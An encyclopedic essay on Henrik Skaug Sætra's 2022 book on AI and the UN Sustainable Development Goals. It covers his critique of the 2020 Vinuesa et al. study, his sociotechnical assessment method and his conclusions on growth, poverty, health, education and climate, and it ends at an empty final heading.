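# Henrik Skaug Sætra's book "AI for the Sustainable Development Goals" (2022)

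## The goals, the book and the debate before it (1987 to 2021)

*AI for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) is a short introductory book by the Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra about the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The member states of the United Nations (UN) adopted these 17 goals in 2015 for the period to 2030. Sætra argues that AI can affect all 17, for better and for worse, and that judging the effect requires asking who builds, owns and uses the technology.

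CRC Press published the book on 24 February 2022 in "AI for Everything", a series of short introductions. It has about 120 small-format pages, with the references starting on page 99. After an introduction, two chapters cover the context and the difficulty of evaluating AI's impact. The next three cover economic, social and environmental development, and the last two give an overall assessment and a conclusion. Sætra wrote all eight chapters himself, whereas *Technology and Sustainable Development*, which he edited the following year, is a collection that includes chapters by others.

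Sætra's earlier work was mostly in political theory (especially Thomas Hobbes and the social contract), environmental ethics and game theory. In a 2023 interview, Pondering AI's *AI for Sustainable Development with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that he later returned to an old interest in programming and began applying political philosophy to technology. He had also spent a couple of years as a sustainability consultant at KPMG, advising on the environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters that companies report to investors and the public. When the book came out he was at Østfold University College in Halden. He has since moved to the University of Oslo, whose staff page *Henrik Skaug Sætra* lists him as an associate professor in a group for regenerative technologies.

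### From the Brundtland report to the 17 goals

The goals rest on the concept of sustainable development, which became prominent in 1987, when the World Commission on Environment and Development, led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, published *Our Common Future*. The commission defined it as development that "meets the needs of the present" without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. Stakeholder Forum's *The Brundtland Report 'Our Common Future'* lists its three components as environmental protection, economic growth and social equity. The UN still uses these economic, social and environmental dimensions, and Sætra built the middle of his book on them.

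In 2000 the UN set eight Millennium Development Goals, with a deadline of 2015. African countries and the least developed countries lagged behind, and the goals on maternal and child health were among those off track as the deadline approached. In September 2015, heads of state and government met in New York and agreed on a successor programme, *Transforming our world*, which took effect on 1 January 2016. It contains 17 goals, divided into 169 more specific targets. The new goals apply to rich and poor countries alike, and they extend to economic growth, consumption, peace and institutions. The governments called them "integrated and indivisible", meaning that they did not agree to pursue gains on one goal at the expense of another.

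SDG 13, on climate action, is a convenient example of how a goal breaks down. The heading is a call for urgent action against climate change and its impacts. The United Nations' *Take urgent action to combat climate change and its impacts* gives five targets below it:

- 13.1: strengthen resilience to climate-related hazards and natural disasters in all countries.
- 13.2: integrate climate measures into national policies, strategies and planning.
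- 13.3: improve education, awareness and institutional capacity on climate change, including early warning.
- 13.a: fulfil the developed countries' commitment to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for the needs of developing countries.
- 13.b: raise the capacity for climate planning in the least developed countries and small island states.

Each target has one or more indicators, the statistics the UN uses to track progress. None of the five targets sets a limit on emissions. Total annual greenhouse gas emissions appear only as an indicator under 13.2. Someone who assesses a technology target by target may therefore find that it helps with planning, warning or finance, but won't find a target specifically for reducing emissions.

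The need for agreement among all UN members also limited the goals. In the Pondering AI interview, Sætra said that they play down matters that are controversial in some countries, such as democracy and LGBTQ+ issues. He also found them quite techno-optimistic, since the UN treats technology as a necessary part of sustainable development. He still thought them useful because they give companies and governments a limited set of agreed headings under which to look for good and bad effects.

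### Counting what AI could do

Researchers had begun to use the goals in this way before Sætra did. In *Applying artificial intelligence for social good* (2018), Michael Chui and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, collected about 160 uses of AI for social purposes. The uses touched all 17 goals and included detecting illegal logging from sound recordings and plant disease from drones. Chui and colleagues found actual deployments for only about a third of them, often small trials. The main obstacles they described were inaccessible data, a shortage of skilled people and the difficulty of keeping a system running after its makers have left. They also set out risks of bias, privacy breaches, unsafe use and unexplainable decisions. They warned against treating their chart of uses per goal as a measure of AI's potential for each goal, because a low number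 might only reflect what they had happened to collect.

Sætra's work responds to *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, a study that Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) published in January 2020. For each of the 169 targets, they looked for published evidence that AI helps to reach it (as an "enabler") or stands in the way (as an "inhibitor"). AI can be both for the same target. The ten authors, half of them at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, defined AI broadly as any software with at least one of six capabilities: perception, decision-making, prediction, the extraction of patterns from data, interactive communication or logical reasoning.

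They described their method as a consensus-based expert elicitation, a structured way of drawing on the judgement of specialists. The specialists were the authors themselves. For each goal, one or more of them searched the literature and assessed every target. Another author, who had not taken part in that analysis and ideally had different expertise, then reviewed the result, and they discussed it until they agreed. Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019), in an early draft with the same title, wrote that the process took about six months of regular meetings. A table in the draft lists a single assessor and a single reviewer for eight of the 17 goals, including those on poverty, gender equality and climate, so the initial consensus on those goals was between two people.

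The authors accepted published studies of AI in real use or in the laboratory, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial applications. They rejected educated guesses, media reports and real-world applications without peer-reviewed research behind them. One study was enough to establish a link between AI and a target, though most targets had several. They concluded that AI could enable 134 targets (79%) and inhibit 59 (35%). Many targets fall into both groups. Under target 1.1, on extreme poverty, for instance, AI can help locate poor areas in satellite images, but it may also increase inequality by raising the qualifications that jobs require.

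Because a single study was enough to count a target, the authors made a second calculation that weighted the evidence by type. They gave a weight of 1 to references that used sophisticated tools and data on the exact issue and had results that generalise. Data-based work of limited generality received 0.75, anecdotal qualitative work 0.5, and purely theoretical or speculative work 0.25. For each target, they kept only the highest weight for benefit and the highest for harm. If a study weighted 0.75 supported a benefit, and studies weighted 1 and 0.25 supported a harm, the target scored 0.75 for benefit and 1 for harm. The table shows the original count and the effect of the weighting.

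| Group of goals | Targets AI could enable | Targets AI could inhibit | Drop in enabled share after weighting | Drop in inhibited share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 67 (82%) | 31 (38%) | 5 points | 13 points |
| Economy | 42 (70%) | 20 (33%) | 15 points | 10 points |
| Environment | 25 (93%) | 8 (30%) | 8 points | 18 points |
| All | 134 (79%) | 59 (35%) | 8 points | 12 points |

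Weighting reduced the overall enabled share from 79% to 71% and the inhibited share from 35% to 23%, so the average benefit had a weight of about 0.9 and the average harm about 0.66. The lower weight for harms could mean that they are less real, but Vinuesa and colleagues offered another explanation, that AI research tends to use quantitative methods, which favour positive findings.

### Two critiques in early 2021

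Most of this work was about what AI could be used for. In *Sustainable AI*, Aimee van Wynsberghe (2021) drew a now common distinction between AI for sustainability, which means using AI towards ends such as the SDGs, and the sustainability of AI, which concerns the effects of developing and running AI itself, above all its energy use and carbon emissions. She cited an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, had caused 96 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 40 days, and asked whether the task justified them. She thought AI for sustainability was out of reach without attention to the sustainability of AI, and wanted companies and public institutions to report the emissions from training and tuning their systems. Her paper is mainly about the environment, and she said she would not address each of the three dimensions. According to *The ethics in sustainable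 AI* (2026), a review of the academic literature, most publications still concern AI for sustainability, the imbalance she complained of, but research on the sustainability of AI has grown rapidly in five years.

Sætra's critique was broader and had a more specific target. In *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals*, published on 5 February 2021, he criticised the 2020 study by Vinuesa and colleagues, which he chose because it was becoming influential and rested on a wide review of the literature. He thought Chui and colleagues had arguably given the more comprehensive and balanced account, though it had received less attention. Much of his argument depends on distinguishing the levels at which AI has effects, and direct effects from indirect ones. His three objections to the 2020 study can be understood without these distinctions.

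Sætra's first objection was that the paper counts effects without regard to their size, which he called a "counting game". A trivial benefit to one target counts as much as a grave threat to another. The objection is sound, and the weighting does not remove it, because the weights reflect the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect. A rigorous study of a marginal improvement gets a 1, while a plausible but speculative argument about a serious danger gets 0.25. The figures 134 and 59 therefore cannot show that AI does more good than harm, or about twice as much good as harm.

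The next objection is that evidence that AI can advance a goal is often also evidence that it can be used against that goal. Sætra took his example from Jon Truby, who had written about AI in finance. Criminals can use models that detect money laundering to learn how to launder money without detection. McKinsey had presented AI as a means of catching poachers, and Sætra pointed out that poachers can use satellite images and prediction systems too. This is a good reason to distrust a long list of benefits beside a much shorter list of harms. It does not establish that the harms are as large as the benefits, since that depends on whether the misuse actually happens, who has access to the models, how good the data are on each side and whether the authorities or the criminals adapt faster.

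Finally, Sætra argued that Vinuesa and colleagues expect too much of empirical and quantitative methods and undervalue theoretical work. Experiments usually take place in closed settings, and their results may not carry over to societies, which are open systems. He also thought it impossible to find empirical evidence of all AI's indirect and long-term consequences. A small change between the two versions of the study illustrates the problem. In the 2019 draft, Vinuesa and colleagues stated that better information about ecosystems may drive the over-exploitation of natural resources. In the published version, they wrote that this "can be conjectured" and that nobody had yet sufficiently documented such misuse. The change was careful scholarship, but under a rule that excludes conjecture, a harm isn't counted until somebody has studied it.

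The complaint is weaker against the headline numbers, because a theoretical paper could establish a link there as well as any other study could. The discount applied only in the second calculation.

Later evidence supports Sætra on the gap between experiments and society at large. Vinuesa and colleagues had listed AI as a possible enabler of every target under the goals on poverty, water and energy (SDGs 1, 6 and 7). *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact on achieving sustainable development goals* (2026), a systematic review, found no adopted use with a direct link to any of these three goals. About 44% of the uses concerned industry, innovation and infrastructure, and 27% concerned health. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because adopted uses may still help the poor indirectly and the review covers a different body of material. But they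 suggest that published research on what AI could do is weak evidence of how people will use it.

Sætra was somewhat hard on the 2020 study, which had itself raised several of the points he criticised it for. The study acknowledged that many of its sources were laboratory work with small datasets or prototypes, which made real-world effects difficult to infer. It cautioned that self-interest was likely to bias researchers and industry towards positive results, and that harms may take longer studies to discover. It found only a handful of applications to the problems of countries without strong AI research, and warned that AI could widen inequality between and within countries. Its abstract also warned that current research overlooks important aspects. Sætra's real objection is that the study put the percentages first, where hurried readers will see them without the reservations.

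Readers can also check the study's judgments, an advantage that the critique does not address. Vinuesa and colleagues published a list of all 169 targets with their reasoning, references and type of evidence for each. A reader who doubts the verdict on target 13.1, for example, can look up the sources and dispute it. Sætra worked mostly at the level of whole goals, and his conclusions rest on his own reading of the literature and his view of the economic system in which companies develop AI. A critic can argue with that reading but has no comparable list to check it against. Sætra described the two approaches as complementary and said both were necessary.

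## How the book assesses AI's effects (2022, chapters 1 to 3)

In the first three chapters, Sætra turns his criticism of the 2020 study into a method for judging AI's effects on the goals. He presents it as a contribution to AI ethics, a field whose researchers mostly study bias, surveillance, manipulation and the power of technology companies. He thinks the SDGs could give these researchers a common set of headings for discussing their findings with other disciplines and the public. He regards the goals as "stretch goals", ambitious enough to encourage radical solutions, and asks only whether AI helps or hinders progress towards them, not whether they are realistic.

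### What counts as AI

Sætra begins with the broad definition of AI that Vinuesa and colleagues used. Most digital technology would qualify under it, so he counts a system as AI only if its effect on sustainability depends significantly on AI. He leaves out digital banks and microfinance, which may reduce inequality by making loans easier to get but do not need AI to do it. An industrial robot that helps workers lift heavy equipment need not involve AI either. He includes social robots for healthcare and therapy because they clearly depend on it.

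The condition removes a common source of exaggeration. In February 2021 Sætra criticised Jon Truby for partly crediting AI with the access to banking that mobile phones gave people in developing countries. He argued that AI is not the cause of a benefit if a device could easily do the same job without it. The condition works well in clear cases, but less well where AI improves an existing service. If a bank that already lends by phone starts using machine learning to decide who gets a loan, AI deserves credit only for the extra loans, and someone has to estimate how many the bank would have made anyway. Sætra doesn't say how large a contribution must be to count as significant.

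### Beyond the successful trial

The core of Sætra's method is rejecting isolationist analysis, the practice of judging a technology by its effect in one use, apart from the institutions, companies and politics around it. He takes the term from Stephen Barley, an American organisation scholar who studies technology and work. Sætra instead treats AI as part of a sociotechnical system, in which technology, the economy and politics shape one another.

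His example is a trial of an AI system that guides city traffic. If the traffic flows better, an isolationist analyst may conclude that AI advances several goals, above all SDG 9 on industry, innovation and infrastructure. Sætra would also ask whether the developers used commonly available data, whether the system is proprietary, and whether it needs computing power that only a few countries have. A city in a poor country may be unable to buy or run a system that worked perfectly in the trial. Since the SDGs call for wide access and less inequality, the trial alone is not enough to show that the system advances them.

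The snowmobile, an example Sætra had cited in February 2021, gives this some support. Its arrival in Skolt Lapland changed social relations and the distribution of wealth and work. A test of the snowmobile's speed over snow would not have predicted those changes, and a list of questions about ownership probably wouldn't have either. The example is good evidence that such wider effects occur, but weaker evidence that an analyst can foresee them.

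Sætra considers much of the earlier work on AI and sustainability partial and isolationist, but he uses it as material for a fuller analysis. His questions can also have favourable answers. For example, a proprietary traffic system may still be cheap, and a city may be able to rent the computing power.

### Direct effects, ripple effects and scopes

A direct effect is AI's own effect on a goal. A ripple effect occurs when AI's impact on one goal changes progress on another. For example, AI may raise economic growth (SDG 8), which may then reduce poverty (SDG 1). Progress on one goal can also hurt others. According to research Sætra cites, action against climate change could undermine 12 other goals.

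The distinction is mainly useful for preventing double counting. Suppose AI helps chemists find a better battery material. Someone who goes through the goals one by one could record separate benefits for energy, climate action, cities and poverty. Sætra would record one direct effect, on innovation under SDG 9, and then trace how it affects the other goals. He expects AI to have a major effect on SDG 9, so a count by goal would repeat this one contribution many times. Tracing the effects also draws attention to the steps in between, such as manufacturing the battery and making it affordable for poor households.

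The same rule should apply to harms. Unequal access to data and computing power can make AI less useful to poor countries in health, education and farming. An analyst who lists this as a separate harm under each of those goals counts one cause three times.

Sætra uses scopes for another purpose, which is to relate effects to a particular company. He adapted them from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for reporting emissions. In his example, an IT company uses AI to reduce the energy use of a client's building:

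- **Scope 1** covers the company's own development and use of AI. It includes the energy saved in the client's building, and also the power use and waste of the company's own computers.
- **Scope 2** covers the electricity, heating and cooling behind the service. If the company uses an outside data centre, the centre's emissions belong here, because they would not exist without the company's activities.
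- **Scope 3** covers everything else before and after the company in the supply chain, from the purchase of computers to what customers do with the system. Customers may use it to cut jobs or monitor staff, but also to improve infrastructure or protect workers' rights.

The company therefore has to weigh the data centre's emissions against the client's saving. This is useful, but Sætra's scopes differ from those in ordinary climate accounts. *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a European technical report, uses scope 1 in the usual sense of direct emissions, such as those from burning fossil fuels. Accountants would normally put cloud computing from another firm in scope 3, and would keep a client's savings separate from the supplier's emissions, because otherwise both companies could claim the same saving. Sætra said that the idea of scopes mattered more to him than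 the details of the protocol. Still, a company that used the same labels in both kinds of account could easily mislead its readers.

### Levels, size and likelihood

Sætra also divides effects by level. The micro level covers individuals and differences within a country, the meso level covers a group, region or country, and the macro level covers relations between countries or the system as a whole. He had introduced the levels in February 2021 and developed them further that July in *A Framework for Evaluating and Disclosing the ESG Related Impacts of AI* (2021), an article on company reporting. Van Wynsberghe, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) reprinted the article in their collection *Towards the Sustainability of AI*.

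In the July article, Sætra considers an AI system that makes workers more efficient. The company becomes more profitable and grows, a meso-level benefit under SDG 8, on decent work and economic growth. The system may also worsen conditions for individual workers, a micro-level harm under the same goal. If the system is proprietary, it could increase inequality at the macro level (SDG 10). An overall score for SDG 8 would hide the conflict between the company and its staff.

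The boundaries between the levels shift somewhat. In February, Sætra used growth in a single country as an example of a meso-level effect, but in July he placed a contribution to economic growth at the macro level. Analysts who want to compare results would first have to agree on where the boundaries lie.

Within each level, Sætra judges effects by their size and likelihood instead of counting them. Some effects are fairly certain and immediate, while others are distant and uncertain. He wants analysts to include both kinds and to treat the uncertain ones as uncertain, which he calls a risk-based evaluation. A serious harm with a one-in-ten chance may then matter more than a small but certain benefit. Unlike the weighting in the 2020 study, this approach accounts for the size of a danger. But Sætra does not specify how to estimate the probabilities, and for many social effects of AI nobody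 has a good way to do so.

### The runner's smartwatch

Sætra's own smartwatch is a simple test case for the method. The watch collects data about his health and fitness, which AI uses to suggest beneficial activities. An isolationist analyst could record a gain for SDG 3 (good health and well-being) and stop there.

Under the book's definition of AI, only the watch's personal advice counts as a benefit of AI, because a watch can measure a pulse or a route without it. The advice directly affects health at the micro level. Sætra weighs this against the manufacture of new equipment and the energy and computing needed to process his data, which affect SDG 12 (consumption and production) and SDG 13 (climate action). In the watch company's accounts, electricity for an outside data centre would fall under scope 2 and parts from suppliers under scope 3. The watch may also widen health gaps, both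 within Norway and between rich and poor countries, because many people cannot afford one.

SDG 3 calls for universal health care and fewer deaths among mothers and newborns, and Sætra reads it as especially concerned with those who are worst off. A slightly better run after work in Norway does little for them. Sætra concludes that one could easily argue the positive effect is marginal at best.

Sætra is probably right that the effect is small, but parts of his argument are open to question. SDG 3 also has a target for reducing premature deaths from non-communicable diseases such as heart disease, which exercise helps to prevent. Many people would buy a sports watch without AI in it, so by his own definition only part of the manufacturing counts against AI. The watch could seriously widen the health gap between its owners and everyone else only if its advice worked very well, in which case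 its benefit would be larger too.

### How Sætra presents the results

The book's way of presenting results comes from the July article, in which Sætra proposed a table for each goal. In the centre is a short summary of the total effect, with the benefits to the left and the harms to the right. The outer columns list the other goals that these effects reach. A cell at the bottom lists the goals whose progress affects this one, such as education and innovation in the case of SDG 8. Guide questions based on AI ethics research tell the analyst what to look for. Those for SDG 8 cover the following matters:

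| | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Monitoring of workers' rights, access to decent work | Surveillance of workers, changes in work through automation |
| Meso | Growth of a business, region or sector, gains for groups such as minorities | Wider differences between groups, growth that excludes some people |
| Macro | Sustainable economic growth | Greenhouse gas emissions from the AI systems |
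| Ripples to | Poverty, health, innovation and infrastructure | Health, gender equality, inequality, climate and life on land |

Sætra told Pondering AI that the book lists questions of this kind, for example about what an AI system would have to do to count as good for education.

He illustrated the need for such tables with Microsoft's sustainability reporting, mainly from 2018 and 2019. He had looked at comparable companies and thought Microsoft neither especially good nor bad. Its reports gave many examples of beneficial AI, such as analyzing Arctic glaciers and detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Sætra pointed out that running AI causes emissions that help melt glaciers, and that people also use AI to make deepfakes. Microsoft's office software may make workers more productive, but employers can also use it to monitor them. His tables would require a company to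 list each benefit beside the corresponding harm.

The Microsoft case convincingly shows what selective examples leave out, but it is not a full test, because Sætra did not complete the tables for Microsoft and was still developing the guide questions. He also allowed companies to concentrate on the goals that matter most to their stakeholders and that they influence most directly. That saves work, but a company could use it to avoid an embarrassing goal. Sætra acknowledged that greenwashing would remain possible. He continued this work on company reporting in *The AI ESG protocol* (2022).

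### Weighing a gain against a harm

The method lists benefits beside harms but has no rule for weighing them against each other. Two careful analysts could fill in identical entries for the system that makes workers more efficient and still write opposite summaries in the centre of the table, because one might think the company's growth is worth some extra pressure on its staff and the other might not. Neither could use the method to show that the other was wrong. In February 2021 Sætra said that he emphasised the overarching effects, which suggests giving priority to the macro level, but he did not say how large a macro-level harm must be to outweigh a given benefit to individuals.

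Sætra defends the method with the argument he had used against the 2020 study, that theory has to complement evidence because nobody can measure every effect. For the same reason, he considers the UN's quantitative indicators relatively insignificant by themselves. He calls his combination of evidence, theory and risk "the only workable foundation" for evaluating AI's future impact on sustainable development.

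This is a good reason to include effects that nobody has measured, but it does not answer the objection about weighing. Even if analysts agreed exactly on how much a system raises wages in one country and how much it widens the gap with another, they might still disagree about whether the gain justifies the harm. A better theory of how AI affects society cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about values, but a principle of justice might. One possible principle is to give priority to the worst off, which fits the UN's pledge to leave no one behind. Sætra comes close to this in his reading of SDG 3, but he does not make it a rule of the method.

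Other assessment methods deal with parts of the problem. In the collection edited by van Wynsberghe and colleagues, Shivam Gupta and Jakob Rhyner present a framework for assessing digital technologies against the SDG indicators. They admit that it may involve subjective judgement, and try to limit this by grading the evidence and relying on stronger evidence where possible. Grading helps establish whether an effect is real, but not how important it is. The Digital and Green Index, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes, is a composite index of the performance of digital and green AI technologies. Such an index can produce a single score, but someone must first choose how much each component counts. If the designers publish these weights, critics can change them and see whether the result changes.

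Benefits and harms are much easier to weigh when they are measured in the same unit. In the interview with Pondering AI, Sætra said that a relatively small cut in emissions from sectors such as construction and concrete could justify a fairly large increase in emissions from AI. Anyone can check such a claim by comparing tonnes of carbon dioxide. A worker's privacy and a company's growth have no common unit, so an analyst has to make a value judgement and should state it openly. It would also help to report how much the verdict depends on that judgement. For the efficiency system, a modest change in the importance given to working conditions could reverse the verdict.

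## What Sætra concludes about the goals (2022, chapters 4 to 7), and how it has held up

Sætra applies his method in three chapters, one for each dimension of sustainable development. Chapter 4, *Sustainable Economic Development*, covers the goals on work and growth (SDG 8), industry, innovation and infrastructure (SDG 9), inequality (SDG 10), and consumption and production (SDG 12). Chapter 5 covers the social goals and chapter 6 the environmental ones. In chapter 7, Sætra assesses AI's overall impact and discusses issues that the SDGs miss and the need to complement them with human rights.

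These chapters build on Sætra's article of February 2021, in which he went through all 17 goals. The conclusions on individual goals given here come from that article, and the book may differ in detail. The book's tone is somewhat milder. Sætra ended the article by warning that AI is closely tied to severe threats to most of the goals. In the book's introduction, he promises a range of cases in which AI helps and adds that he is not arguing against AI.

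### Five groups of goals

Sætra grouped the goals by how strongly AI affects them, whether it does so directly, and whether the effects spread to other goals. The table shows his groups beside the shares of targets that AI could help or hinder, which he quoted from Vinuesa and colleagues.

| AI's effect, according to Sætra | Goal | Helped | Hindered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact, strong ripple effects | SDG 8, work and growth | 77% | 25% |
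| | SDG 9, industry, innovation and infrastructure | 91% | 34% |
| Direct effects that spread | SDG 3, health | 69% | 8% |
| | SDG 4, education | 93% | 60% |
| | SDG 11, cities | 90% | 10% |
| | SDG 16, peace, justice and institutions | over half | 15% |
| Direct effects that spread less | SDG 5, gender equality | 44% | 31% |
| | SDG 10, inequality | 75% | 55% |
| | SDG 13, climate | 70% | 20% |
| High impact, mainly indirect | SDG 1, poverty | 100% | 43% |
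| | SDG 2, hunger | 69% | 13% |
| | SDG 12, consumption and production | 59% | 16% |
| Minor effects | SDG 6, water | 100% | 28% |
| | SDG 7, energy | 100% | 40% |
| | SDG 14, oceans | not quoted | not quoted |
| | SDG 15, life on land | 88% | 8% |
| | SDG 17, partnerships | 15% | 5% |

Many of these percentages are not counts of whole targets, because they come from the second calculation in the 2020 study, which weighted the evidence by type. SDG 9, for example, has eight targets, and no whole number of them makes 91%. Sætra mistakenly treated the unweighted figures as potential effects and the weighted ones as proven effects, although both rest on published studies. This does not affect his groups, but it makes the unweighted figures look more speculative than they were.

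Sætra disagrees most with the 2020 study on poverty, water and energy, where he expected AI to have only indirect or minor effects. The 2026 review of adopted uses fits his ranking better.

Parts of the ranking are hard to defend. Sætra cited research showing that climate change threatens 16 of the goals, yet he placed climate action among the goals whose effects spread little. He put energy in the last group, though he acknowledged that better access to it in developing countries would help industry and growth.

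For several other goals, his main concern was who would control the technology. Cameras and predictive policing may make a city safer, but governments can also use them to control its inhabitants. Automated decisions could in principle avoid human prejudice against women, but people choose the data and build the systems, and most developers are men. Under SDG 16, he worried about manipulation and political polarisation. He expected expensive farming systems to help rich countries most, and pointed out that those countries already produce more food than they need without ending hunger elsewhere. At sea, AI can help inspectors monitor fish stocks, but illegal fishers can use it to find them and avoid the inspectors. He thought AI itself would do little for international partnerships, but that sharing the technology should be one of their main tasks.

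### Innovation and growth

Sætra considered innovation to be AI's most important contribution to the goals, so he counted under SDG 9 many of the benefits that others had listed under different goals.

But SDG 9 also calls for domestic technology development in developing countries and for affordable, equitable access to infrastructure. In 2021 a few countries developed most AI, and most of the profits went to the companies that controlled the data. An American or Chinese company could therefore make a discovery that benefits science while the gap between rich and poor countries widens.

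Sætra reached a similar conclusion about growth. AI clearly creates economic value, but he found little evidence that it promotes the inclusive and sustainable growth that SDG 8 calls for, including at least 7% a year in the least developed countries. Start-ups in developing countries often end up with Western owners, which some writers call a new colonialism. On decent work, he expected inclusive growth to create jobs, but also expected automation to hurt the worst off and employers to use AI to monitor and manipulate their staff.

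His argument about access needs some revision. Several companies now release capable models that anyone can download and adapt. A university in a poor country can build on such a model without training its own or sending its data abroad, so calling AI mostly proprietary is no longer accurate. But computing power remains concentrated. Only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models, and they decide what to release. Users also need chips, reliable electricity and people who can maintain the system. About a third of humanity was still offline in 2024, according to the *AI for Good Impact Report* (2024) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Downloadable models mostly help institutions that already have some technical capacity. That is a much larger group than the companies Sætra had in mind, but it leaves out many of the people the SDGs are most meant to help.

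### Poverty and inequality

Vinuesa and colleagues concluded that AI could help with all seven targets on poverty and hinder three of them. Sætra thought this misleading. In his view, AI affects poverty almost entirely through economic growth, so the benefit depends on whether the poor share in that growth. He doubted that they would, because inequality had increased as the economy grew after the rise of the large technology companies. He added that growth combined with rising inequality leaves more people in relative poverty.

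This last argument works better for some targets than for others. Target 1.2 is to halve poverty according to national definitions, which may be relative. Target 1.1 is to end extreme poverty, originally defined as living on less than $1.25 a day, and growth can lift people above a fixed line even if the rich gain much more. China's growth since the 1980s lifted a very large number of people above that line while inequality rose. Sætra also gave little weight to direct uses of AI, such as the satellite maps of poor areas in the 2020 study, which could help a government decide where to send aid.

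Still, someone has to show that such uses reach the poor and help them. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, criticise "AI for good" projects for unclear aims and a lack of evaluation of their effects. The projects may be working, but without evaluations a long list of them is poor evidence of progress against poverty.

There was less disagreement about inequality itself. In Vinuesa and colleagues' assessment, SDG 10 had one of the highest shares of targets hindered by AI, and Sætra thought AI's overall effect on the goal was probably negative. He saw inclusive growth as the most likely way for AI to reduce inequality, but did not expect AI to produce such growth.

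### Health

Sætra expected AI to improve health through medical research, and thought it might offer therapy to people who cannot see a human therapist. He was more sceptical of exercise and diet technology, such as his smartwatch. In the Pondering AI interview, he described a pattern across the book in which AI often benefits individuals, but the major problems arise between groups with and without access to it.

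Breast cancer screening is a good test of this, because there is now strong evidence of a benefit. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). The AI system sorted the images for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every image without AI. The rate of false alarms was the same. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

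The trial measured detection rather than deaths, but its result is far more important than a better run after work. However, all the women in the trial already had access to screening, which many women elsewhere lack. Screening coverage ranges from 83% in Denmark to 0.25% in North Macedonia, according to the review *Breast Cancer*. Only 6% of Nigerian women have ever been screened for breast cancer, according to a government report covered in allAfrica's *Nigeria: Only 6% of Nigerian Women Screened for Breast Cancer*. The World Health Organization found that 87% of women with breast cancer in high-income countries survive for at least five years, compared with about 42% in low-income countries (UN News, 2026).

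A country with few radiologists might gain more than Sweden from the saved work. But women also need a clinic with a mammography machine, and treatment if they have cancer. Free screening does not guarantee equal access either. In Chile, where the public health system offers free mammograms, women in the lowest income groups were almost 50% less likely to have one, according to the review *Regional Inequities in Mammography Access and Utilization in Latin America*.

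Among women who do attend screening, AI need not increase inequality. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and found no systematic differences between demographic groups. When the researchers then tried the system at 12 sites, they found that its threshold for flagging a case needed recalibration. A hospital without the staff to make such checks could get worse results from the same software. Sætra was right to worry about access, but the main obstacle here is the lack of screening and treatment, which AI did not cause.

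### Education

Sætra thought AI tutors could bring affordable teaching to remote areas. Better education in developing countries would help with growth, innovation, institutions and equality. But the tutors would have to work in many languages and subjects, and he feared that companies would focus on their profitable home markets. In that case, AI would increase inequality in education.

The language barrier is now lower than Sætra expected, because general-purpose chatbots work in many languages and often have free versions. It is less clear how much students learn from them. He told Pondering AI in 2023 that an educational system could benefit many students if a teacher used it well and critically.

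Sætra wrote that tutoring systems had "proven their potential". Those systems were built for teaching, and their results may not carry over to a chatbot that will write a student's essay on request. This complicates his emphasis on access, because giving more students a good tutor would reduce inequality, but a tool that does their homework might leave them all worse off.

### Climate

Sætra thought AI could help the climate by improving policy decisions and making industry and infrastructure more efficient. He also mentioned geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), which he called controversial. He weighed these possible benefits against the emissions from training AI models, and noted that companies use AI as much to extract oil and gas as to plan wind farms. The 2020 study counted 70% of the targets as helped by AI, but this could not show whether AI benefits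 the climate overall, because no target under SDG 13 sets a limit on emissions.

In the oil and gas example, AI that makes extraction cheaper may lead people to burn more fuel, and the extra emissions could be many times those from AI's own computers. Sætra did not estimate either amount.

Sætra concluded that AI would probably have to be separated from an economic system driven by conventional growth before it could do much good for the climate overall. His evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. A carbon tax or a cap on emissions can make it profitable for companies in a growing economy to use AI to save energy, and AI would still need electricity and equipment outside such an economy. By 2023, Sætra himself was willing to accept higher emissions from AI in return for cuts in larger sectors.

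The overall balance is still hard to measure. Sætra and Lyng (2025), in *Untangling the Life Cycle Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, call for better methods and models to understand AI's environmental effects. Figures on data centres' electricity use give only part of the answer, because data centres also run email, video and banking, and the figures leave out chip manufacture and the emissions that AI helps other industries cause or avoid.

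### Counting benefits and harms by the same rule

Several of these conclusions depend on Sætra's rule that an effect counts as a benefit or harm of AI only if AI is a main cause of it. He applied the rule strictly to benefits, excluding digital banking and pointing out that many smart-city technologies and many technologies that empower women do not need AI. Yet under SDG 12 he counted smart televisions as a harm, because owners have to replace them when new apps no longer run on them. A television can become obsolete in this way whether or not it contains AI, so by his own rule he should have excluded this harm too.

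Sætra could reply that AI is central to the data economy in which companies sell such products, and that his method requires looking at the whole system. But mobile banking is part of that economy too. An analyst can assess either AI alone or the whole digital economy, as long as the scope is the same for benefits and harms.

Sætra's results depend partly on whether one counts only AI or the whole digital economy. If only AI counts, his case that AI could do great harm to sustainable consumption is weaker, though his concerns about biased decisions and the emissions from training models remain. If the whole digital economy counts, wider access to loans and payments becomes a benefit under the goals on poverty and inequality, two of those he was most pessimistic about.

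### What the goals leave out

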